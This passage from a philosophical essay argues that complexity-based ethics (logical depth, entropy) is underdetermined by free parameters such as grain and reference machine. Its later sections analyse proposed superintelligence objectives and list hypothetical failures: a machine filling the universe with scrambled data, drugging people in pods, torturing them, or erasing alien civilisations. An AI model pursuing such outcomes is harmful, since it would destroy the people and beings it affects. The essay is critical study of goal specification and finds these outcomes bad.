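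The theorem also requires the agents to share their observations and probabilities. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell reported that two agents whose probabilities differ only slightly can have very different natural latents. The theorem does not cover Anna and Ben from the argon example, because Ben's membranes let him observe something that Anna cannot, but it would apply if she had membranes too. So it can explain why observers with the same means of observation agree, but not which means an observer ought to have.

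### Twelve hours, grouped by three or by four

Some sets of macrostates are self-contained, meaning that we can predict the next macrostate from the present one without knowing anything more about the microstate. *Software in the natural world (2024)* develops a version of this idea called computational closure. It represents a process by the smallest machine that predicts the process as well as its past allows. A macroscopic level is computationally closed if we can obtain its machine by grouping the states of the microscopic machine. We can then describe that level completely without the full microscopic theory, much as we can understand a program without knowing about the transistors. A process may have several such levels, with the higher ones coarse-graining the lower.

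The self-contained descriptions of a system do not have to form a single sequence from fine to coarse. A clock that shows only the hour cycles through twelve states. Grouping the hours by their remainder after division by 3 gives a self-contained cycle of three macrostates, and grouping them by their remainder after division by 4 gives a self-contained cycle of four. Neither grouping refines the other, and nothing in the clock's dynamics makes either one the real level of detail.

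The choice changes which of two collections of a hundred clocks is more orderly. Suppose the clocks in collection A show 3, 6, 9 or 12, with 25 clocks on each, and those in collection B show 4, 8 or 12 in nearly equal numbers. A macrostate records how many clocks have each remainder.

| Grouping of the hours | Entropy of A (bits) | Entropy of B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 3 | 200 | 352 |
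| Remainder after division by 4 | 349 | 158 |

Collection A is far more orderly than B when we group the clocks by their remainder after division by 3, because all of A's clocks have the same remainder. B is far more orderly when we divide by 4 instead. All the clocks advance together, so these figures never change, and watching for longer would not help us choose between the groupings. Someone who wants to ring a bell every third hour has a reason to group by 3, and someone who changes shifts every fourth hour has a reason to group by 4.

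Most groupings of a real system's states are useless for prediction. Even for a clock, which is unusually tidy, grouping the twelve hours into {1, 2, 5} and the rest fails. The clock stays in the first group after 1 o'clock but leaves it after 2 o'clock, so the current group doesn't determine the next one. The dynamics therefore exclude the great majority of groupings, including contrived ones that would make any arrangement look orderly. For a gas near equilibrium, the remaining groupings may be close to a single family based on conserved quantities such as energy. Organisms and computers can be predicted at several levels, and the choice among them depends on what one wants to predict or do.

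## Does the dependence leave a complexity goal underdetermined?

An agent told only to keep the clocks orderly has no reason to group the hours by three rather than by four, and so cannot tell which of the two collections to prefer. The same difficulty yields a general argument against any goal of the form "make complexity as large as possible":

1. The measure of complexity has a free parameter.
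2. Admissible settings of the parameter rank some available outcomes differently.
3. No non-evaluative fact selects one setting.
4. So the goal does not settle which outcome is better.

A non-evaluative fact is one we can state without saying what is good, such as a fact of mathematics or physics. Premise 1 is true of every measure discussed so far. Vidal and Delahaye mention a further parameter for logical depth, the point in the past from which to count an object's history. For a human being this could be birth, the parents' birth, the origin of life or the origin of the universe. Premises 2 and 3 are disputable, and both depend on what "admissible" means.

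### Versions in print and on forums

Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, comes closest to this argument, but applies it only to ethics based on entropy. Floridi holds that agents ought to prevent and remove entropy in the world of information. Zenil objects that entropy depends on the feature one measures, so anyone who wants to minimise it must first make "an arbitrary choice". One can then adapt the goal to almost any purpose by lowering the entropy of one feature while raising that of another. He thinks an ethics of logical depth mostly avoids this problem, because depth does not depend on a choice of feature and depends on the programming language only to some extent. That is roughly right for strings, but a forest must first be encoded as a string, which requires choosing which features to record.

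Zenil also complains that logical depth doesn't settle whether one may kill a neighbour, since the killing might raise or lower the depth. This is a different problem from underdetermination. Once someone has fixed the machine, the cutoff and the grain, one of the two outcomes is deeper, even if nobody can work out which. If the goal were underdetermined, even an agent who knew everything about both outcomes would have no answer.

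McAllister's *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content* in effect supplies the first two premises for effective complexity, although he was writing about information, not value. *Effective Complexity* (2020), a reply in the *Journal for General Philosophy of Science*, accepts that a thing's effective complexity is not unique but holds that a suitably defined context could in principle make it unique. Scientists usually have a context already, because they are trying to explain something specific. Someone who holds that complexity is good in itself would have to say which context counts.

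A bolder version came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the AI researcher Jessica Taylor debated a writer who wanted to define moral value in physical terms. The writer argued that a shaken bag of popcorn simulates a sleepy cat's brain under one mapping from physical states to computations, and terrible suffering under another. If all such mappings are equally good, one could prove any physical system morally superior to any other. Taylor answered that this shows that the judgement isn't objective, but not that it is inconsistent. Changing the reference machine also lets one "prove" that any bit will probably follow any sequence. People live with that, she said, because the machines that predict strange things look weird. She admitted that it is hard to say what is weird about them without referring to another machine.

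Taylor is right that the two rankings are consistent, since the first outcome can be more complex at one grain and the second more complex at another. The argument above needs only the weaker claim that an agent who knows both facts still cannot tell from the goal of maximising complexity which outcome to choose.

### Changing the machine

If every universal machine is admissible, premise 2 is true of any two outcomes, because an engineer can always build a new machine on which the more complex one has a short program. The goal then doesn't rank any outcome above another. We could instead admit only the machines on which K is always within c bits of its value on some ordinary machine U. Then, by the 2c rule, two outcomes whose complexities on U differ by more than 2c have the same order on every admissible machine.

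If c is 829 bits, the length of Tromp's interpreter for Brainfuck, then 2c is 1,658 bits. Destroying the last copy of *War and Peace*, if it changed nothing else, would reduce the world's complexity by three or four million bits. This is far more than 2c, so the world without the novel would not be more complex on any admissible machine. Destroying the only copy of a 600-character sonnet would reduce complexity by at most about 840 bits, which is less than 2c. The world without the sonnet could therefore be more complex on some admissible machine, though that machine would have to be rather unusual.

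So premise 2 is true of the choice of machine, but only for small differences, and the range of affected differences doesn't grow as the outcomes get larger. Aaronson likewise writes that the choice of programming language "can be shown not to matter much". This limit isn't guaranteed for sophistication or logical depth at a fixed cutoff.

### Two plains

There is no such limit for a change of grain. Suppose an agent has to maximise the K of a picture of a plain, and can cover the plain in one of two ways. It can scatter a single layer of black and white specks of dust, each a micrometre wide, with the colours at random. Or it can pave the plain with slabs a metre wide, tossing a coin to decide whether each slab is entirely black or entirely white.

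At the micrometre grain, the picture has one black or white cell for each square micrometre, so the speckled plain contains 10^12 coin tosses per square metre. At the metre grain, each cell covers one square metre and records the percentage of it that is black, rounded to the nearest whole number. On the speckled plain, that percentage typically differs from 50 by only 0.00005 percentage points, so every cell is recorded as 50. The paved plain has one coin toss per square metre at either grain, because at the micrometre grain a short instruction enlarges each slab to a million by a million cells. The table gives rounded complexities in bits and leaves out the fixed instructions.

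| Area and grain | Speckled plain | Paved plain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km², micrometre | 10^18 | 10^6 |
| 1 km², metre | 30 | 10^6 |
| All land on Earth, micrometre | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^14 |
| All land on Earth, metre | 60 | 1.5 × 10^14 |

The speckled plain leads by about 10^12 bits per square metre at the finer grain, and the paved plain leads by about one bit per square metre at the coarser grain. Both leads grow with the area, so on a large enough plain they exceed any constant. Over all the land on Earth, even the smaller lead is about 700 times 2c in Ebtekar and Hutter's pessimistic case, where the machines' interpreters take up 12 gibibytes. An agent could therefore agree with everyone about the machine and still not know whether to scatter dust or lay slabs, because that depends on the grain.

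Complexities measured at two scales constrain each other to some extent. Averaging is a short program, so a coarser picture can be more complex than a finer one by at most a constant. The finer picture can be more complex than the coarser one by at most the amount of detail that the averaging discards. Suppose we double the width of the cells from one micrometre to two and record only how many of the four grains in each cell are black. Each cell then loses at most log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, because there are at most six ways to place a given number of black grains among four. Over a square kilometre this comes to about 6.5 × 10^17 bits. The bound grows in proportion to the area, even for such a small change of scale.

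Entropy behaves the same way. In large collections of clocks like those grouped by three and by four, the lead approaches 1.6 bits per clock in one direction and 2 bits per clock in the other.

The example can be rebuilt for those who value organised complexity and don't care about coin tosses. By logical depth, neither of the original plains is worth anything. Suppose instead that the agent colours the dust on a square kilometre according to the output of a computation that takes 10^24 steps and has no shortcut. It writes each 0 as a black particle next to a white one and each 1 as a white particle next to a black one, which keeps the average at 50 per cent black. It chooses the slabs by a similar computation of 10^20 steps. At the micrometre grain, the dust is then ten thousand times deeper than the slabs. At the metre grain, the dust is a uniform grey and therefore shallow, while the slabs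 keep their depth of 10^20 steps.

### What "admissible" has to mean

If every setting that a mathematician can write down is admissible, the argument would rule out every goal that mentions a quantity, because someone could define a contrived ruler on which any road is the shortest. If only the correct setting is admissible, premise 2 is false by definition. A more useful middle option is to call a setting admissible if it satisfies the theory's own definition of its measure, and if no mathematical or physical fact gives a reason to reject it that would not count equally against its rivals. This plausibly excludes a machine with a million coin tosses built into its hardware. Premise 3 then means that more than one setting is admissible.

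Many facts single out a particular length, such as the Planck length, the width of a hydrogen atom or the smallest detail a human eye can see. But such a fact selects a grain, in the relevant sense, only if it also gives a reason to count structure at that scale and not at others.

The finest possible grain has the best claim, since one can compute every coarser picture from the finest one. But in a closed system with deterministic and reversible laws, the complexity of the exact state hardly changes over time, so the goal would be determinate but nobody could do much to advance it. If we measure only a part of the world, the finest grain mostly picks up the jostling of molecules. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had a similar worry about *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, a proposal for the goal of a superintelligent AI. The AI would maximise

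g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h),

where D(u) is the logical depth of the universe and D(u/h) is its depth for a computer that already has a description h of humanity. The commenter expected some irrelevant micro-scale property, such as temperature, to dominate the result. The proposer replied that h contains the higher-level features, which means relying on a description of humanity to bring them in. An earlier version of the proposal, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, admits to having glossed over the precision parameter and lists the representation of the universe's state among the open problems.

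*Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* also calls the universal machine a "hidden term" and suggests using a machine that simulates physics. Nothing in the universe could then compute a state faster than the reference machine does. This choice is attractive because it ties the running time to how long things take in the world. But a simulator must receive the state in some format and to some precision, so at best this settles which machine to use, not how finely to describe the state.

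When a system changes, its physical dynamics rule out most ways of grouping its states. The two plains do not change, so at every grain the present state perfectly predicts the future state, and the test rules out no grain. The same is true of a painting on a wall or a book on a shelf.

Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents do better at first. The colour of a slab is a natural latent, because any patch of the slab reveals it and, once we know it, one patch gives no further information about another. In randomly scattered dust, different patches share nothing except the proportion of black. Counting only natural latents would therefore favour the paved plain, as most people would probably want. But the theorem doesn't specify what the parts should be, and the count for the dust whose colours come from a computation depends on that choice. Each grain of this dust reveals the colour of its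 partner, so if the parts are single grains, there is one natural latent for every pair, or half a trillion per square metre. If the parts are hand-sized patches, none of these remain.

Chu (2008) gives a more general reason to doubt that anything could narrow the choice. Chu argues that people have no basic agreement on what complexity is, so no criterion can decide whether a proposed measure measures it, and recommends giving up complexity as a formal notion. A defender of the goal could instead give up the ordinary notion and declare that the good is, say, logical depth on Tromp's machine at a grain of one micrometre.

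The goal of maximising complexity at a grain of one micrometre is determinate, which exposes a gap in the argument that a complexity goal is underdetermined. Even if no non-evaluative fact selects a setting, an evaluative one might, since it could be a basic evaluative truth that micrometre structure is what matters. The conclusion therefore depends on assuming that the goal contains no such truth, which is fair to Vidal and Delahaye, who specify no grain. Anyone who adds one needs a reason for choosing one micrometre over two. They might test each grain by whether its results match our existing views about particular cases, but then those views would determine the choice of grain. Zenil makes a similar point about ethical frameworks in general, that one can evaluate a framework only from the standpoint of another.

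### Ranking only where all settings agree

A defender could accept all three premises and still keep part of the goal by counting one outcome as better than another only if it is more complex at every admissible setting. This partial order leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Little of the goal is lost when the setting is the choice of machine, since only pairs that differ by less than about 2c go unranked, but much of it may be lost when the setting is the choice of grain.

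A rough estimate can use seven grains from a micrometre to a metre, each ten times as wide as the last. It assumes that a plain's irregularity at each scale is an independent random share of what that scale can hold. Each finer grain has a hundred times as many cells, so the detail it adds almost always outweighs everything coarser. The ranking of two plains at each grain is then practically an independent coin toss, and it is the same at all seven grains for only about one pair in sixty.

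Real outcomes are surely less erratic than this. A forest has more structure than a car park at the scale of leaves, branches and stands of trees, so the rule may well favour the forest at every scale people would think of. The rule could still fail to favour it if the admissible grains go down to single molecules, because sun-baked tarmac might hold more random motion than the cool ground under the trees.

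The conflict also shrinks when the agent can combine scales. Suppose it tosses a coin for each square metre and, depending on the result, scatters the dust there so that 40 or 60 per cent of the grains are black. At the metre grain, this mottled plain is as complex as the paved one, with one bit per square metre. At the micrometre grain, it has 0.97 bits per dust grain, against 1 for the speckled plain. With 49 and 51 per cent, the loss at the finer grain falls to 0.03 per cent. Coarse structure takes up so few bits that an agent can add it with almost no loss of complexity at the finer grain. Premise 2 is about *available* outcomes, and when mottling is available, an agent has little reason to lay slabs, whichever grain it uses to measure complexity. It faces the original dilemma only if limited resources or other circumstances force it to choose between the scales.

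Agents with incomplete rankings can also do badly over a series of choices. Suppose an agent plans to pave two square kilometres and receives an offer to speckle one instead. The two plans are unranked, so it may accept. Someone then offers to let it pave one square kilometre instead of speckling. Those plans are unranked too, so it may accept again. It would then pave half the area it first planned to, which is worse at every grain. It can avoid this by refusing any plan that is worse than one it has already given up, but then what it should do depends on past offers as well as outcomes.

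### Averages and uncertainty

Averaging over the settings also restores a complete ranking. For machines, Young proved that this is equivalent to choosing a single machine. For grains, the result depends on the weights and the unit. If we average the raw complexities of a square kilometre of each plain, the micrometre grain determines the ranking unless the metre grain has about a trillion times its weight. If we average bits per cell instead, the speckled plain scores 1 at the micrometre grain and almost 0 at the metre grain, while the paved plain scores the reverse, so equal weights produce nearly a tie.

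Adding the grains in between does not help, because someone has to decide how to space them. If all widths from a micrometre to a metre count equally, 99.9 per cent of the weight falls on cells wider than a millimetre, where the speckled plain is a uniform grey, and the paved plain scores about a thousand times higher. If every power of ten counts equally, half of the weight falls on cells narrower than a millimetre, and the speckled plain scores about 25 times higher. Both spacings look neutral, so the weights are a new free parameter that influences the result as much as the grain did.

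An agent could treat the right grain as uncertain, much as people can be uncertain whether animals count morally, then give each grain a probability and choose the action with the highest expected value. This makes sense for someone who believes that there is an evaluative truth about the grain, but if there is none, the probabilities are not about anything. Even a believer would have to decide how much a bit at one grain is worth compared with a bit at another, which is the same choice of unit as in the averages. Hedging is still sensible under this approach. An agent unsure of the grain would probably mottle the plain, which does well whichever grain is right.

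### Whether theories of welfare are any better off

Vidal and Delahaye point out that happiness theories also face choices about distribution and measurement, and the comparison is stronger than their brief remarks suggest. Suppose a policy raises Carla's welfare by 3 units and lowers Dan's by 2, so the total rises by 1. If we measure Dan's welfare in units half as large, he loses 4 and the total falls by 1. Changing the relative scale of two people's welfare can reverse a difference of any size in this way, so a sum of welfare is as sensitive to the choice of scale as complexity is to the choice of grain.

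A welfare theorist can still reply that the scale stands for something. If pleasure is a real feature of experience, then Dan's loss either is or isn't greater than Carla's gain, and a scale can get this wrong. The two plains have no hidden quantity that the two grains measure more or less accurately. We know the complexity at both grains, and the disagreement remains. Someone who denies that there are facts about how one person's welfare compares with another's should conclude that total welfare is underdetermined too. Economists who take this view often fall back on the Pareto criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses. The equivalent for complexity is to rank outcomes only where all grains agree.

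Complexity also leaves open how to divide the universe into components, whereas welfare is already divided among those who have it, apart from a few philosophical puzzles about where one mind ends and another begins. Vidal and Delahaye describe five possible goals: the depth of the whole, the sum of the depths of its components, their product, the depth of the poorest component and that of the richest. All but the first depend on the choice of components, and their examples of components are humans, countries, celestial bodies and galaxies. A library holding a thousand copies of one book has about the depth of one copy if it counts as a single component, but the sum is a thousand times as large if each copy is a component.

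### What a goal needs beyond objectivity

The complexity of a plain measured at a resolution of one metre is as objective as a car's speed relative to the road. But unless outcomes rank in the same order under every choice of resolution or reference frame, something must also determine that choice before the measure can guide action.

A goal's purpose often settles the observer's choices. A speed limit of 50 km/h does not mention a frame of reference, but the law exists to protect pedestrians and prevent collisions. Pedestrians and buildings are at rest, or nearly so, relative to the road, so the law measures speed relative to the road. Goals that treat complexity or order as a means to something else work in the same way. An engineer who wants work from two kinds of argon has reason to measure negentropy relative to the membranes in the workshop, and a conservation agency that protects a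 forest for its birds can choose a grain that matters to birds. But if complexity is good in itself, it has no further purpose that could determine the grain.

Telling all agents to maximise complexity at their own grain would still give each a determinate goal, as egoism does. But Vidal and Delahaye wanted an ethics that humans, robots and extraterrestrials could share, and two agents who follow this rule with different grains might undo each other's work, one sweeping away dust to lay slabs and the other grinding the slabs to dust.

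## Do human values return through the free choices?

The grain at which complexity is measured determines whether an agent maximising it scatters dust or lays slabs, so someone has to choose the grain. They could choose it without regard to anyone's interests, say by drawing a width at random between a micrometre and a metre. That gives the agent a definite goal, but nobody can explain why structure at that width matters more than structure at twice the width. Or they could try several grains and keep one at which forests and symphonies score higher than gravel and static. People can accept that ranking, but only because they chose the grain to produce it. The objection is that an ethics of complexity is therefore either arbitrary or an ordinary human ethics in mathematical notation.

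Arbitrary choices do no harm where people only need to agree. It hardly matters whether a country drives on the left or the right. A convention about the grain would likewise stop two agents from undoing each other's work, but they would follow it for the sake of agreement, whereas a complexity ethics claims that complexity is worth having even if nobody agrees about it.

The charge that free choices let human values back in applies less to the choice of machine, because switching between ordinary machines doesn't reverse large differences in K, and Solomonoff could even welcome a machine with its user's knowledge built in. The charge is most serious for choices that can reverse large differences and that no observation could correct, such as the grain or how to add up the depths of different things.

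### Judgements in the ethics of organized complexity

Vidal and Delahaye want a foundation that does not refer to cognitive agents, yet they appeal to human judgement throughout their case for logical depth. Their first requirement is that a universal ethics justify the values human societies share. They cite research reporting that all societies condemn murder, theft and lying and prize health, friendship and freedom. They also expect a universal ethics to give value to works of art, libraries and museums.

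They judge rival measures by the same standard. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures complexity by the energy that flows through a system per unit of mass. They object that no energy flows through a painting or a sculpture, so both would be worth nothing. They also object to measuring complexity by the energy needed to make a thing, because an aluminium ingot takes a lot of energy to produce and is not particularly complex. They reject Kolmogorov complexity because random strings score highest, and "we intuitively know that randomness is the opposite of organized complexity".

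Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge some of the human values involved, writing that the definition of logical depth "embeds two core values". These are the scientist's preference for short explanations and the view that a thing has more value the harder it would be to rebuild. Neither follows from the mathematics, since someone could accept every theorem about depth and still think a deep object is merely hard to make.

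Vidal and Delahaye make more judgements when they apply the measure. They list a musical piece "translated into 0 and 1" among the deep strings. A score contains the notes, while a recording also contains the echoes of the concert hall, and a program that reproduced the recording might spend most of its steps on the echoes. Choosing the score is sensible because listeners care about the notes. Minimalist art poses the opposite problem, since a plain white canvas has hardly any depth. Vidal and Delahaye suggest that its depth may lie in the new relations it establishes between the work and the world, so they widen the object being measured until a work they consider valuable also counts as deep.

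The choice of when an object's history begins has similar effects. Counted from its own beginning, a newborn baby has almost no history and an old oak has centuries, but counted from the origin of life, both have billions of years. Vidal and Delahaye leave the starting date open and note that the same question arises for measures of the energy a thing requires.

Vidal and Delahaye also leave open how to combine the depths of different components, because each of their five goals has arguments in its favour. Suppose one policy leaves two people with depths of 9 and 1, in some large unit, and another leaves them with 4 each. The first policy gives the higher sum (10 against 8) and the higher maximum (9 against 4), while the second gives the higher minimum (4 against 1) and the higher product (16 against 9). Vidal and Delahaye acknowledge that the goals "underlie different philosophical, political,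 and ethical choices". Theories of happiness face the same choice, but they were never meant to do without agents who value things.

The clearest case is the genius, to whom a strict application of Vidal and Delahaye's ethics would at first sight give more value than to an average person. They answer that "we generally assume that all human lives have equal value", that denying it would cause social and political difficulties, and that equal rights seem most compatible with democracy and hence with "global social efficiency". This could mean that equality leads to more complexity in the long run, which is an empirical claim and might be false, or that equality is a fixed assumption that the theory must fit. For political regimes, unlike for individual people, they would follow the measure even against common opinion. If totalitarian societies turned out to be better at preserving and creating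 complexity at all levels, they write, such societies "should be preferred", although they believe that democracies do better.

In physics, the same reliance on judgement is much less of a problem. Aaronson and colleagues chose apparent complexity for their simulated coffee cup partly because, of the measures they considered, it arguably "matches our intuition most directly". They are uneasy about logical depth because a short, fast program can draw a picture that many people would find complex. They also ask whether blurring an image tells us about the image or only about "quirks of the human visual system", and then defend the blurring on physical grounds. They set out to explain why the cup looks complex halfway through the mixing, so they need a measure that matches what people see.

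### Humanity as an input

Some proposals put humanity into the formula openly. *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* describes a machine of unlimited power and looks for a goal that would stop it from ending human history. The proposer's first formula was

f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u),

with D(u) and D(u/h) again standing for the depth of a future universe u without and with the description h of humanity as an input. The proposer claimed that this would preserve humanity "without implicating human values". The revised formula, g(u) = D(u) − D(u/h), counts the steps that having h saves. According to *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, h might include human DNA, the structure of our brains, our culture and technology, and perhaps the whole record of history.

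The table gives both scores for four futures, assuming that h has a depth of 10^30 steps, running times add, and no shortcut exists.

| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | First formula | Revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human civilisation continues | 1.001 × 10^33 | 10^33 | 0.999 | 10^30 |
| A sealed archive of h and nothing else | 10^30 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 10^30 |
| A copy of h, scrambled over and over | 1.001 × 10^33 | 10^33 | 0.999 | 10^30 |
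| Crystals that owe nothing to humanity | 10^33 | 10^33 | 1 | 0 |

The first formula scores the crystals highest, the opposite of what the proposer wanted. The revised formula corrects this, so the proposer, too, adjusted the mathematics until it gave the answer people hoped for.

The revised formula still does not distinguish the other three futures. Bennett's slow growth law implies that if a short program computes a future from h, that future's score cannot be much higher than humanity's depth when someone set the goal. Everything people do afterwards adds equally to D(u) and D(u/h), so it cancels out.

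This supports several objections that commenters raised. One predicted that the machine would repeatedly apply a scrambling function to h and fill the universe with the result. The proposer was not convinced, but on the assumptions above this future scores as well as any. Another commenter expected people to end up drugged in pods, fed selected information through audio and video, because human freedom would be inefficient. The proposer replied that the goal would favour freedom, since choices are among the most computationally complex things people do. But choices made after the description h was written do not raise the score.

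Another objection was that h does "almost all of the work", so one might as well instruct the machine not to let h cease to exist. The sealed archive shows how close the formula comes to that instruction. If h described an ant colony, the same formula would reward preserving ants. The proposer replies that h can contain everything that might matter, so nobody has to work out in advance which parts are human values. But h would then also contain smallpox and the history of torture, and the formula does not distinguish these from the rest.

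A formula built around humanity does not necessarily favour human welfare either. A critic of the first formula asked why it would rank a future where he stubs his toe below one where he doesn't. The proposer answered that the formula was only meant to keep humanity in existence. The critic found it suspicious that a solution to the larger problem could not solve the smaller one, and suggested that a machine might torture people if pain made them think harder.

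But the formula can be biased against everyone else. Suppose we count parallel steps, as Machta does, so that the depth of two independent things is that of the deeper one. If an alien civilisation has a depth of 10^40 steps and humanity 10^30, then a universe containing both has a depth of 10^40 whether or not the computer has h. The revised score is 0, and the machine could raise it to 10^30 by erasing the aliens and all trace of them. The proposer had mentioned "unnecessary militancy against extra-terrestrial life" as a possible effect of the first formula.

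### Floridi's levels of abstraction

In Floridi's information ethics, as Brey (2008) summarises it in his critique *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, everything that exists can be described as an information object, and every information object has intrinsic value and deserves moral respect. This value is minimal, and other considerations can easily override it. The basic principle does not mention humanity, but seeing a person, a book and a pebble all as information objects requires choosing a level of abstraction, meaning which features to consider. This choice plays much the same part as the choice of grain does for entropy.

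Floridi (2008), in *Information Ethics*, replies to critics including Bernd Carsten Stahl, who doubted whether the theory's claim to universality was clear or even consistent. The worry is that either any level of abstraction is as good as any other, or one level must be right for everybody. Floridi rejects both alternatives because levels serve purposes. A child can treat his father's shoes as ships, but that level is useless to someone who wants to sail to America. A building looks different to an architect, a lawyer and a banker, and none of them has the right level for every purpose. He says an informational level "does a good job" for discussing ethics in an inclusive way that does not centre on human beings.

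This is a good answer to the charge that anything goes, but it makes the choice of level depend on the purpose. Anyone who aims to include everything has already assumed that ethics should cover pebbles and files. Someone who aimed to prevent suffering could use Floridi's argument to choose a level that picks out nervous systems and leaves out pebbles. The informational level therefore suits an ethics that values everything, but it gives no independent reason to adopt one.

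Brey objects that people do not normally assign intrinsic value to information objects, so Floridi needs strong arguments that they should. Himma, in *There's something about Mary*, likewise finds the arguments insufficient and the thesis implausible by ordinary intuitions. *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology* criticises the idea that value is a basic category of what exists. Floridi replies that what people value is a sociological question, and that many people in the past saw no intrinsic value in slaves, women or foreigners. He would reverse the burden of proof and treat everything as valuable until someone shows otherwise.

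He is right that a survey could not settle the question. But the historical comparison is weaker than it looks, because slaves suffered and protested, whereas a pebble does neither, and slave owners knew from their own lives that suffering matters. Reversing the burden of proof also does not rank things by value. If a fire threatens both a library and a heap of gravel, both have minimal value, and the reason to save the library has to come from another level of abstraction, which people would presumably choose because they read books.

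### Choosing a measure by judgement

A defender of complexity can accept most of this and deny that it is an objection. Nobody derives an ethical theory from mathematics alone. Philosophers compare general principles with their considered judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure, a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. By that standard, Vidal and Delahaye did nothing improper when they rejected a measure that ranks noise above novels. They relied on human judgement to choose a measure, as people do when they choose happiness, rights or any other foundation for ethics.

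People can also use a principle chosen in this way to correct the judgements that led them to choose it. They first told hot from cold by touch, and built thermometers that roughly agreed with it. They now trust the thermometer over touch when a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. The comparison has a limit, because temperature also explains when ice melts and how far a gas expands, so trust in thermometers no longer depends on touch. Depth explains how much computation it takes to rebuild an object, but no experiment could confirm that more depth is better.

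Still, a measure that humans chose can favour outcomes that are bad for them. A commenter on *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence* asked why a machine maximising depth should keep human brains, when it could overwrite them with a program that solves logic puzzles. Suppose that simulating a brain takes 10^15 steps a second. Eighty years of life then take about 2.5 × 10^24 steps, which a supercomputer running at 10^18 steps a second can perform in 29 days. If the supercomputer spends two months on a calculation with no shortcut and stores the result in a file, the file is about twice as deep as the part of a person's history that nobody else shares. The evolution of the species doesn't change the comparison, because other people preserve it. An agent that could save only the person or the file, and was maximising the depth of the world as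 a whole, would save the file.

Vidal and Delahaye could reply that a living person may go on to create more complexity, which, under their third imperative, agents should promote. But the supercomputer can also keep computing, and at that speed it adds another lifetime's depth every month.

### Origin, content and survival

The claim that human values return through the free choices can mean three things. The first is that humans made the choices, which is true of every proposal discussed here. It is also true of the metre and the Celsius scale, and a measure that humans devised need not favour humans.

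The second is that the finished definition refers to humans or their purposes. The test is whether an extraterrestrial who knew nothing about us could apply the definition if it were written out in full. Logical depth on Tromp's machine, at a grain of one micrometre and with a stated cutoff, passes in principle. The revised formula fails unless the extraterrestrial is also given h. Vidal and Delahaye's ethics fails once they add that all human lives have equal value, or that losing an old telescope matters less if newer ones serve the same function, since a telescope's function depends on what people want to see.

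The third claim is that the ranking favours human survival. The charge does not establish this, because plain depth can rank a file above a person, and an archive can satisfy even a formula that explicitly includes humanity.

An ethics based on complexity is not parochial merely because humans devised it, but its human origin does affect its authority. Suppose people choose a grain of a tenth of a millimetre because that is about the finest detail they can see. An extraterrestrial could easily apply this definition, since it specifies only a length, but would have no reason to if its own eyes could pick out single cells. So where neither mathematics nor physics gives a reason to adopt a particular measure, people's reasons for adopting it do have a human bias.

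Adding human-centred content to protect people makes this problem worse. An extraterrestrial could not apply the rule that all humans count equally until it learned which animals are human, and it would probably ask why the rule leaves out its own species.
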